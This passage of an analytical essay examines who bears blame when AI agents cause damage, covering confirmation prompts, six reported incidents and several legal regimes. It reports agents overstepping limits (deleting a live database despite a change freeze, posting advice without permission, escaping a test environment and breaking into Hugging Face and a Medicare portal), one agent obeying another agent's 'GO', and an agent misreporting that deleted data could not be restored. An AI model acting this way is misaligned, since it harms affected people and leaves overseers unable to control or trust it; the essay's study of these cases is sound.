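Whether a prompt shows what the approver needs depends on who will read it. A line of code might be enough for a programmer but useless to the restaurant employee. Developers can use the information they give their own automated checks as a guide to what a prompt should include. For example, auto mode now receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unfinished work, and it checks whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination. A person deciding on the same action needs those facts too, in words she can understand. If the developer gives them to the software but leaves them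 out of the prompt, it probably cares less about the human step as a safeguard.

*Can the employee realistically refuse?* When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to continue. A human refusal should also lead to a safer alternative, or to a colleague who can help. If clicking "no" leaves the employee with a broken website and nobody to ask, she has a strong reason to click "yes". Faas's drone experiment showed that people can feel responsible for a choice even when none of their options would have helped, so a "no" button alone is not enough to make refusal a realistic option.

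*Does anyone measure how many harmful actions the prompt catches?* Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Neither a count of approvals nor a record that every prompt was answered can show that. Anthropic deserves credit for measuring its prompts and publishing a result that made its earlier default look poor. A deployer that relies on approvals without testing them does not know whether they are a safety control. It might simply be naive, but it has less excuse once a test has shown that its staff miss most dangerous commands.

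Who bears the loss from an approver's mistake is indirect evidence of whether a confirmation prompt is a safety control or a transfer of liability. A developer that pays part of the loss has a financial reason to improve the prompt, while one that has moved the whole loss to users must rely on other motives, such as its reputation. But a developer might write a harsh contract on its lawyers' advice and still build excellent prompts. A developer's approach is worrying when its prompt catches little, its contract puts the whole loss on the user, and it has no plan to change either.

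*Would the firm keep the prompt if approval had no value as evidence?* Anthropic partly answered this for Claude Code when it replaced most of the prompts by default. It gave up many recorded approvals after finding that they caught few dangerous commands, which is hard to explain if it valued them mainly as protection against blame. But it had other reasons to remove them. It reported that among business customers adopting auto mode, users completed about 25 percent more code changes, and its terms still made users responsible for the agent's actions. If the restaurant company would stop paying for an hour of careful review a day once nobody could use the log against an employee, it was paying mainly for the log.

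A payment mandate would fail this last test because its stated purpose is to prove authorisation. That purpose is legitimate, since sellers and banks need such proof and a user may need it to dispute an order she never authorised. A confirmation prompt would be legitimate too if its developer presented it honestly as a record. The problem arises when a company treats the record as a safeguard and gives the agent more access because of it.

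## Who was blamed when AI agents caused damage

Public incidents involving AI agents are rarely as simple as the case of the restaurant employee, who read one box and clicked yes. In the six below, an agent used access it already had, gave advice that a person followed, or acted while nobody was supervising it. The company involved has confirmed each incident, at least in outline.

| Incident | What the agent did | Whether a person approved it | What people could have known | Whom the company blamed |
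|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a customer's live database | No, and the customer had forbidden changes | That the agent could reach live data | Itself |
| Amazon Web Services, December 2025 | Reportedly deleted and rebuilt a live system | Engineers let it make changes, but it is unclear whether anyone approved the deletion | How much access the agent had | The user |
| Amazon's online shop, March 2026 | Gave an engineer inaccurate advice | The engineer followed the advice | That the advice came from an old page, if the tool showed its source | An engineering team and, in part, its own systems |
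| Meta, 2026 | Posted flawed advice on a staff forum | Nobody approved the post, but an employee acted on it | Unclear | Unclear |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Broke into an Australian government website | No | That the test lacked the usual safeguards | Itself, mostly for its late warning |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Broke into another company's systems | No | That agents had already escaped their restrictions | Itself |

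### "User error" at Amazon Web Services

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon both sells and uses. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let Kiro change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

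Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The company also told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It called AI's involvement a coincidence, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

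Amazon has a good point about permissions. If the engineer's account had been unable to delete the system, Kiro could not have deleted it either. An engineer with the same access could have done the same damage by typing the wrong command. Restricting the account prevents both accidents, even if nobody is paying attention. A person who grants an agent far more access than it needs can therefore be a cause of the harm, and sometimes the main one.

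Kiro's choice was also a cause, if the newspaper's sources are right. Gizmodo accepted Amazon's argument that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that no person had. The risk also depends on how often such errors happen. An engineer who knows the system might never think of deleting it to fix a fault, so excessive permissions might do no harm for years. They become more dangerous if an agent treats deletion as an ordinary repair. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Comparing error rates on similar work would be a better answer than calling the agent's involvement a coincidence.

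"User error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. An engineer who had more access than expected may not have granted it. The Decoder reports that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. Those decisions are mainly the organisation's. GeekWire reported that a senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", which, if true, means managers had a chance to prevent them.

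That employee said there had been at least two outages. Amazon denied that a second one had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in the company.

How much blame the engineer deserves depends partly on whether she saw and approved the deletion or had turned off Kiro's prompts earlier. Amazon's remark about Kiro's default suggests that one of these happened, but does not make clear which.

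AWS afterwards required peer review for access to live systems and gave its staff more training. A second reviewer is a sensible protection against user error, so these measures are weak evidence against the claim of user error, although The Decoder thought they fit poorly with it. The new review requirement does suggest that AWS had previously left too much to one person.

Amazon did not name the engineer, so public blame fell on an anonymous "user". Amazon's statement still fits part of Elish's definition, because it blames a human and clears the product. GeekWire noted that stories about AI-caused outages are particularly unwelcome to a company that sells AI tools. Unlike at Three Mile Island, where early news coverage concentrated on the operators, reporters here blamed the machine first, and the company then shifted the blame to a person.

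### Replit's apology

Five months earlier, Replit had responded very differently to an agent with too much access. The company sells an agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying it out and describing the results on social media. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

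Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post reproduced by NDTV and wrote, "Unacceptable and should never be possible." He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit also began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, and started work on a mode that would let the agent discuss plans without changing anything.

It is hard to blame Lemkin for the deletion, because he had forbidden it in advance and the agent never gave him a chance to refuse it. He did try out an experimental tool on live data, which an engineer could reasonably be advised not to do, but Replit's product is meant for people who may not know how to keep the two apart.

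The agent also produced an apology, calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". That sentence is not an acceptance of responsibility, or even reliable evidence of what went wrong. The agent had told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by returning to an earlier version, but he then recovered it himself. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim next time.

At both Replit and AWS, an agent could change a live system that it should not have had access to. Masad treated this as a flaw in the product, while Amazon treated it as a user's mistake. This difference is partly justified, because Replit could separate the databases for every customer at once, whereas Amazon says that Kiro's users must configure which actions it can take. But Amazon both developed Kiro and deployed it through AWS, so blaming the user still left the responsibility within the company.

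The incentives also differed. Lemkin was a customer with a public audience, and a refund was a cheap way to repair the relationship. An employee has more to lose than a customer does by contradicting the company in public.

### Acting on an agent's advice

An agent can also cause damage without touching the system, if a person follows its advice. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

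Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account that the tool gave the bad advice. The old wiki was also a cause, and might have misled an engineer who read it directly. But an engineer reading the page might have noticed its age, which an AI tool's confident summary can hide. Amazon was fairer in the rest of its explanation, where it said its systems had let an engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have.

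The *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. According to Roytburg, someone removed the reference before the meeting. They may have done so to protect Amazon's AI programme, or to correct a mistake, since Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI.

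The newspaper also reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, noted both that report and Amazon's denial that it required this approval. Only the peer review that followed the December outage is therefore confirmed. A sign-off rule might catch bad changes, but it would also make a senior engineer answerable for the work of both a colleague and an agent.

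At Meta, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. When an employee acted on the answer, large amounts of company data became visible to unauthorised engineers for over two hours. This account comes from *The Information*, as summarised in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta confirmed that an incident occurred and gave it its second-highest internal severity rating.

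The agent posted its answer without permission, so the colleague had no chance to check it before others could use it. How responsible the person who acted on it was depends on whether she knew that an agent had written it and whether she could have tested the advice first. An answer on a staff forum may look as if a colleague has endorsed it. ITPro's headline is about the engineer who trusted the agent and exposed the data, and it leaves out that the agent posted without permission. Elish collected headlines of this kind, but a single headline is weak evidence about the coverage as a whole and no evidence about whom Meta held responsible.

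### Breaches that nobody approved

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The nearest thing to an approval came from a second agent. The first agent had written in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. The second agent then posted "GO", with a six-minute deadline, on a message board the agents had improvised. The first agent treated the message as authorisation, although the second had no authority to give it.

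People at OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI had also run the tests without some of its usual safeguards. It later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios reported the missed warnings under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

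OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and blamed its training methods, its safeguards and how it had escalated warnings. It did not single out the staff who responded on 5 July, who could easily have become moral crumple zones because they were close to the problem and lacked important information.

Outsiders could check only part of this account. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings in May and the response on 5 July fell outside that period. Forlini also noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. The prompt might show how far OpenAI's instructions had encouraged the agents' actions.

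OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests because of the attack and found another breach. On 18 June, an agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It obtained non-public data after the website denied it access. The portal held no personal medical records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

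An OpenAI spokesperson said that "our models took actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". These descriptions are accurate enough, but they make it easy to blame the agent, even though OpenAI chose to run it without the safeguards of its public models. Albanese also criticised the company for taking too long to tell his government.

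OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, saying, "Our response here was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). The company had known about the breach since August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address.

Documents released in November show that the government was also slow. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. Nearly twelve weeks had already passed before OpenAI sent the agency anything, though the staff who checked that inbox would be easy to blame for the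 delay.

### Whether a firm can be a crumple zone

Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for humans. Even if it covered firms, OpenAI would be a poor example, because OpenAI was blamed and also had the most control. It built the models, chose the safeguards and ran the tests.

A firm with little control could still take the blame for another firm's failure. If Lemkin had never recovered his database, the executives listed in it would probably have complained to SaaStr, and some might never have heard of Replit. Suppose a large developer hires a small contractor to set up a test, an agent escapes, and the developer blames the contractor's configuration. The configuration may be a real cause, just as the permissions were at AWS. But if the developer removed the agent's safeguards and only the developer could monitor it, the contractor would be in much the same position as a blamed operator.

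Firms can usually protect themselves better than employees can, through contracts, insurance and lawyers. A small contractor that depends on one large customer may have little of this protection, so extending the term "moral crumple zone" to such firms seems reasonable. The term makes less sense for a large developer that takes the blame for its own product.

A firm that accepts blame can also shield the people inside it. In its statement, OpenAI mentions "an internal team" and the leaders of the July response, but does not identify who decided to run the tests without the usual monitoring. This protects junior staff from being scapegoated, but it may also protect the executives who had the power to decide otherwise. Kwon apologized on behalf of the company, so his apology does not identify who made the decision either.

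### What six incidents can show

Amazon is the only one of these four companies known to have publicly blamed a user, and its statements don't show how common that response is. OpenAI's acceptance of blame is equally hard to generalise from, because there was no approver it could have blamed. Replit took the blame even though a user was closely involved, but he had expressly forbidden the change.

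The cases that become public are also unusual. These came to light because employees talked to reporters, a customer posted about his experience, or a company disclosed a breach. An employer that dismissed someone over an agent's mistake would have little reason to announce it, so the clearest moral crumple zones may be missing. The successes of human review are missing too, because an approver who reads a prompt and stops a deletion doesn't make the news. More incidents may emerge, since OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was reviewing tests going back to November 2025.

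None of the six cases is known to involve a person who read an accurate confirmation prompt and approved the harmful action, so they cannot show how companies treat approvers like the restaurant employee. The AWS outage might come closest, but Amazon has not said what its engineers saw before Kiro acted.

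## What approval changes in law

A company can blame a user in a press statement without proving anything, but a court has to apply a legal rule to the evidence, and the effect of an approval depends heavily on which rule applies. A click can end a buyer's right to undo a purchase but have little effect on whether her bank must refund a payment. In a negligence case, approval is one piece of evidence among several, and under European data-protection law, approval given without real review may make no legal difference.

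### Undoing a mistaken purchase

Section 10 of the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is an American contract rule that deals directly with confirmation steps. The act is a model law, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

Suppose a customer wants two chairs at $50 each but types 22 on a shop's website, which accepts orders automatically. Arizona's version of the rule, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, lets an individual avoid the effect of an error she made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The shop's ordering software is its electronic agent. If it charges her $1,100 without letting her check the order, she can cancel. If it first shows "22 chairs, $1,100" and she clicks "confirm", she loses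 this right, even if she didn't read the page.

That is usually fair. Anyone who can buy chairs can check a quantity and a price, so the page prevents many mistakes.

To rely on section 10, the customer must also notify the shop promptly when she discovers the error, take reasonable steps to return the chairs, and not have benefited from them. If she uses the extra 20 at a party first, she loses the right. The rule protects an "individual", so a company probably cannot use it, and it is unclear whether an employee who orders on a company's behalf can.

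A shop can remove the right by adding a confirmation page, but not by writing "all sales are final" in its terms, because the D.C. Code's *Section 28-4909* bars the parties from varying this part of the rule by agreement. A customer who clicked "confirm" may still rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which can release a buyer if the seller had reason to know of her error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that books a hotel in France and leaves a note saying that the guest is coming for a conference in Paris, Texas. The note would give the hotel reason to suspect a mistake.

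The rule fits AI agents awkwardly. If a customer's own agent orders 22 chairs by mistake, the error was made by software, not by her, and the software was arguably hers rather than "another person's". Stanford Law School still applies section 10 to agents that buy for customers, and advises their providers to include a review step because customers may otherwise be able to reverse the purchase. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also treats the section as a protection for users of such agents. On that reading, a confirmation prompt in the customer's agent could remove her right to cancel.

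The narrower reading is closer to the legal text, and it avoids making the shop bear losses caused by an agent it neither built nor chose. But it is harsh on customers. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, section 14 of the same Act allows two programs to form a contract that no human reviewed, so a customer could be bound by an order she never saw.

Some lawyers already recommend confirmation prompts for their value as proof. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides on AI agents and the law, calls human confirmation "legal evidence" as well as good design. Developers may therefore know that prompts can protect them from liability, though this doesn't establish why any particular developer uses them.

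### Payments made with the user's login

Regulation E, a federal rule, protects American consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. If a thief uses a stolen debit card and the owner tells her bank within two business days of learning of the theft, she loses at most $50. The rule covers only personal accounts, so it would not help the restaurant company.

A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave that person her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, she is therefore fully liable if a relative or co-worker to whom she gave access takes more than she allowed.

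Suppose a user gives an AI agent her bank login and tells it to pay a $60 bill, but it pays $600. The agent is not a person in law. A court might treat it as her tool, in which case she made the payment herself, or decide that the developer made the payment using access she had given it. Either way, the bank probably does not have to refund the extra $540, although she could ask the recipient to return it or claim compensation from the developer.

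The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that Regulation E has no clear framework for such disputes. It agrees that sharing a login presumably counts as a way of authorising payments, but doubts that the rule settles what should happen when an agent orders the wrong quantity or pays a mistaken price that a human would have noticed.

A confirmation prompt therefore makes little difference to the user's claim against her bank, because she took on most of the risk when she shared her login. Unlike the customer who bought chairs, she gains no right if nobody asks her to confirm. She has more reason to want a prompt that shows the amount, since stopping the payment may be her only reliable protection.

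If a criminal steals the login from the agent and uses it to transfer money, the transfer should count as unauthorised. If the criminal instead tricks the agent into making the payment, the answer is less clear, because the user gave the agent access. A separate federal rule limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but it does not apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A cardholder who gave her agent the card number would struggle to argue that the agent had no such authority.

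### Approval as evidence of carelessness

The electronics shop never dealt with the agent, so it would probably bring a negligence claim. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that existing tort law can handle most such cases with modest changes. A court would ask whether the defendant could reasonably rely on the agent, which depends on whether the agent suited the task, how closely someone supervised it, and how much of its reasoning that person accepted without checking. A doctor who examines every scan herself and uses software as a second check may be more careful than one who uses no software, but a doctor who accepts everything the software reports has a weaker defence.

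Herbosch argues that the agent's unpredictability is a weak excuse, because the law requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable. The restaurant company did not have to predict that the agent would delete this shop's orders. It is enough that the company could have foreseen that an agent with a server's password might delete important data. Kolt is less sure that a foreseeability requirement suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Herbosch's argument works best for systems with limited tasks, and he accepts that it may weaken as agents become more general. But data loss is such an obvious danger of server access that the restaurant company could not easily call it unforeseeable.

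The employee's approval could help the company as evidence that someone supervised the agent. But if a reasonable person in her position would have refused, it is also evidence of carelessness, for which the company may have to pay.

Herbosch argues that the standard should depend on what people know. He would judge a well-informed expert who freely chose a simple tool almost as severely as under strict liability. Someone without expertise may have no practical way to supervise the agent except by relying on its explanation. He also sees a compelling argument for slightly relaxing the standard for people who oversee repetitive work, because they cannot maintain constant attention and frequent warnings make them less alert. A court that accepted this would be more lenient towards the employee facing her hundredth prompt than towards an engineer who approves one major change a week.

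American courts sometimes assess care with a formula named after Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. A precaution rarely removes the whole risk, so *B* is best compared with the expected loss the precaution would prevent.

In the year-of-prompts example, careful reading cost $7,000 and prevented $21,000 in damage, so skipping it would be negligent. If the approver didn't understand the commands, careful reading might raise the share of harmful actions she caught from 10 percent to only 15 percent. It would then prevent only $1,500 in damage, so skipping it would not be negligent under the formula. The company might still be negligent for giving her a job she could not do. The calculation counts the shop's whole loss, even if the company expects to pay only part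 of it.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, Htin argues that the formula breaks down in such cases. A hospital might buy software because it can detect patterns that doctors cannot see, then ask doctors to verify its findings. Htin says that the burden of checking then approaches infinity. A simpler explanation is that a doctor's check takes time but prevents very little harm. He warns that a regulator who demands a task people cannot reliably perform effectively requires them to breach their duty.

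Htin proposes that courts judge whether a firm took reasonable care by how it prepared and supported the human in charge of the system. A deployer would be negligent if it gave someone that role without designing the work around human abilities. It might have to train approvers on how the system fails, or make them reason for themselves before seeing its answer. In his example, a judge must record her reasoning before seeing a defendant's risk score. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it could prove that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Both the developer and the deployer would have to monitor the system after release and report failures.

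These duties would lead a court to consider why the restaurant company gave server commands to an untrained employee. But they are mostly proposals, and the defence for developers could let a developer with complete records escape liability even if its confirmation box was useless.

Approval also affects how a jury divides fault. Herbosch argues that the developer's liability should fall as the deployer's responsibility rises, especially if the deployer had good information. A prompt that plainly warned the employee would therefore strengthen the developer's case, while one that said "clear temporary files" would weaken it. If the approver is also the victim, her share of the fault reduces her compensation. She may lose her claim against the developer if the court finds that she knowingly accepted the risk.

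### Whether the click breaks the chain of causation

The developer might go further and argue that the employee's click was an intervening act, meaning an event that broke the chain of causation between its product and the loss. If that argument succeeded, the developer would owe nothing, however badly it had designed the approval box.

Herbosch thinks this defence is unlikely to matter much in cases about AI, because one party can be negligent by making another party's negligence possible. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a careless party generally remains liable for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct careless. If a confirmation box is badly designed because hurried people will click through it, a hurried click is the risk its developer should have guarded against. The jury in *Benavides* likewise held Tesla liable, although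 it put two-thirds of the fault on the driver.

If the employee understood the warning and approved the deletion to hurt a rival, the developer would have a much better argument that she broke the chain of causation. Herbosch also notes that under English law, a later person's gross negligence can release an earlier person from liability. But he thinks a broad defence would encourage developers to draw attention to users' mistakes instead of preventing harm.

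The design of the prompt can also count against its developer. American courts often judge a product's design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Herbosch includes better interfaces for human oversight among these alternatives. The shop could argue that the prompt should have named the orders about to be deleted. The employee's mistaken approval would then be evidence that the design misled people. However, American product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses, so the dispute over whether deleted records are property would arise here too.

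### Authority and control in agency law

In agency law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. The principal can be liable for an agent's wrongful act if she authorised it or later ratified it, meaning that she accepted it as her own. Kolt adds that a principal can also be liable for negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent. He uses these rules as a guide for governing AI agents and does not claim that courts should apply them directly.

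Clicking yes before the deletion resembles authorisation, and accepting the result later resembles ratification. If approving commands is part of the employee's job, she gives that authority on the restaurant company's behalf, so the company cannot disown the deletion by saying that she approved it. But a click on a misleading summary would not authorise the deletion, and a person does not normally ratify an act without knowing the important facts.

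Kolt warns that basing liability on control could create bad incentives. A person is less likely to be liable for an agent that acts more independently, so a company might reduce its liability by removing approval prompts and letting its AI agent run alone. Liability for negligent supervision would limit this problem, since the decision to stop supervising can itself be careless.

Kolt suggests a more practical approach, which is to consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Relevant facts include who saw the results of safety tests and who could change the agent's design. The employee would have had neither the test results nor control over the design, while the developer would probably have had both. This is a guide for lawmakers, and an American court could still find the employee negligent.

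### What California and Colorado have changed

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The restaurant company, its employee and the agent's developer therefore could not defend themselves by saying that the agent alone had chosen the deletion.

The law still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, so the developer can still tell a jury that the employee clicked yes. Defendants who cannot blame the machine have more reason to blame one another. Some mock jurors assigned more fault to the user once they could no longer blame the AI. Courts will also have to distinguish the forbidden argument that the AI acted autonomously from permitted evidence that the defendant did not cause the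 harm.

Colorado's 2026 law has a narrower rule, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as dividing responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It applies to claims under state antidiscrimination law about important decisions that automated technology materially influenced. The rule could cover a lender's use of biased screening software, but it would not cover the deletion of the shop's records.

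The words "materially influenced" appear to cover decisions that a person formally made. If a loan officer signed whatever the software recommended, her signature should not take the case outside the rule. The law also divides fault between developers and deployers, which gives the lender less reason to blame the officer.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, roughly its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. High-risk uses include recruitment and decisions about credit. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust automated results too much.

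Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An employer that demanded a decision every two seconds would struggle to claim it had met this duty, and a signature from someone with no power to refuse would not be enough.

Htin criticises such laws for requiring a human to be present without ensuring that the human can oversee the system. This is too strong a criticism of the AI Act's text, since both articles require much more than presence. But it may prove right in practice, because the Act does not specify how much time an approver needs or how many errors she must catch. A company might satisfy an inspector with a training certificate while its staff miss most harmful actions.

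The EU has also postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The restaurant's agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Under the AI Act, a provider or deployer that breaches its oversight duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for small firms. The Act does not provide compensation, so a victim who wants it must use another law, such as national negligence law, where a breach of those duties could be useful evidence. The EU proposed making negligence claims easier to prove when AI was involved, but later abandoned the plan.

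### The new European product liability rules

The new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against developers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. Liability is strict, so the victim must prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

Under Article 13, the compensation a developer owes can depend on whose approval contributed to the harm. Suppose a defective agent deletes a family's photographs, and restoring them costs 2,000 euros. If a visiting repairman approved the deletion, his mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the family, although national law may let the developer recover some of the money from him. If a family member approved it despite a plain warning, a court may reduce the compensation, perhaps by half to 1,000 euros, or refuse it altogether. The same applies to the fault of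 anyone for whom the victim is responsible.

Article 15 prevents a developer from limiting or excluding this liability to the injured person by contract. Terms that make the user responsible for all of an agent's actions would therefore not defeat the family's claim. A court could still consider a family member's fault, but it would have to examine what she did and could not rely only on her acceptance of the terms.

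Victims also get help with evidence. Htin writes that a court must presume a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to explain how the AI caused the harm. This slightly overstates the rule's generosity, because the victim must still show that the link is likely. The developer can then try to disprove the link.

The directive would not help the electronics shop, because it compensates only natural persons and its protection for destroyed data excludes data used for professional purposes. In the EU, the shop would have to rely on national law, which might treat the employee's approval as evidence of negligence. Under the directive, a third party's click does not affect a family's compensation, but that rule does not cover many of the business losses that agents may cause.

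### When a human signature may not count

European data-protection law has the clearest limit on nominal approval. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

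A firm might try to avoid the restrictions on fully automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. European data-protection authorities reject this in their guidance if the employee's involvement is only token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused a loan after receiving the applicant's score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could lose protection, because the agency would deny making the decision and the bank would be unable to explain the score.

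The case suggests that a court will consider the software's real influence as well as who formally decides. It does not directly settle how much human review is enough, because it did not concern an employee who approves everything. If a loan officer refuses nearly everyone with a low score, her signature is unlikely to keep the score outside Article 22. The lender has a much stronger argument if she examines the application and often departs from the score.

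This is almost the reverse of the American rule for mistaken purchases, under which the chance to correct an error can matter even if nobody uses it. The difference is reasonable because a buyer can protect herself by reading the order, while a loan applicant cannot make the officer read her file. Under the data-protection rules, an organisation that unlawfully relied on the automated decision may have to compensate her for the damage.

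| Rule | Effect of approval | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 10 | A chance to correct the order removes this right to cancel | The buyer, unless the law of mistake helps her |
| Regulation E | Little, if the user had already shared her login | Probably the user, in a dispute with her bank |
| American negligence law | Evidence of supervision or carelessness; rarely frees the developer by itself | The parties at fault, with employers often paying for employees |
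| California's AB 316 | Defendants may still blame the approver, but not the AI's autonomy | The parties at fault |
| Colorado's 2026 law | A formal sign-off probably does not avoid the rule | The developer and deployer, by relative fault |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Counts as oversight only if the person can do the job | No compensation rule; the provider or deployer may be fined |
| Product Liability Directive | A third party's click does not reduce compensation, but the victim's own fault may | The developer, and the victim for any reduction |
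| Data-protection law, Article 22 | Nominal approval probably does not count | The organisation that broke the rule |

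## How accountability could be allocated

When an agent causes damage, a court usually decides afterwards who pays, and the employee who approved the action may not know until then what she was risking. Lawmakers could settle more of this in advance, and companies could do so in their contracts. They might assign the loss to the people with effective control, to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, to the deployer as if the agent were its employee, or to the developer, however careful the developer was. Under any of these rules, they would also have to decide when the approver remains liable.

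### Liability in proportion to control

A court could divide the loss according to how able each party was to notice and stop the harmful action. The restaurant employee, who could not read the command, would owe little, and the developer and the restaurant company would owe most of the shop's $100,000 loss.

Dividing responsibility according to how much control each person had is the most direct remedy for a moral crumple zone, and it follows the moral principle that people should not be held responsible for what they could not prevent. Its main drawback is that it requires evidence of control, which nobody has a way to measure. Disputing the employee's share may be worthwhile for a $100,000 loss, but for a $2,000 loss the dispute would cost more than the loss itself.

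The rule could also reward a company for giving up control, which is the bad incentive that Kolt sees in agency law. A court could reduce this incentive by counting the control a company could reasonably have had as well as the control it used. A developer that could have made deletions reversible would then gain nothing by leaving them permanent. But the court would have to know what the extra control would have cost to decide whether the company could reasonably have had it.

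### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do so is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Suppose the approver who answers 120 prompts a day and receives six harmful requests a year is a self-employed programmer whose time is worth $60 an hour, and that each harmful action causes $2,000 in damage. Reading every prompt carefully takes her 56 minutes a day longer than clicking quickly, which costs her about $14,000 a year. It stops 4.2 more harmful actions a year, which saves $8,400. Even if she had to pay for all the damage herself, she would be $5,600 a year better off clicking quickly. Making her liable would therefore change who pays for the damage without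 making her read the prompts carefully.

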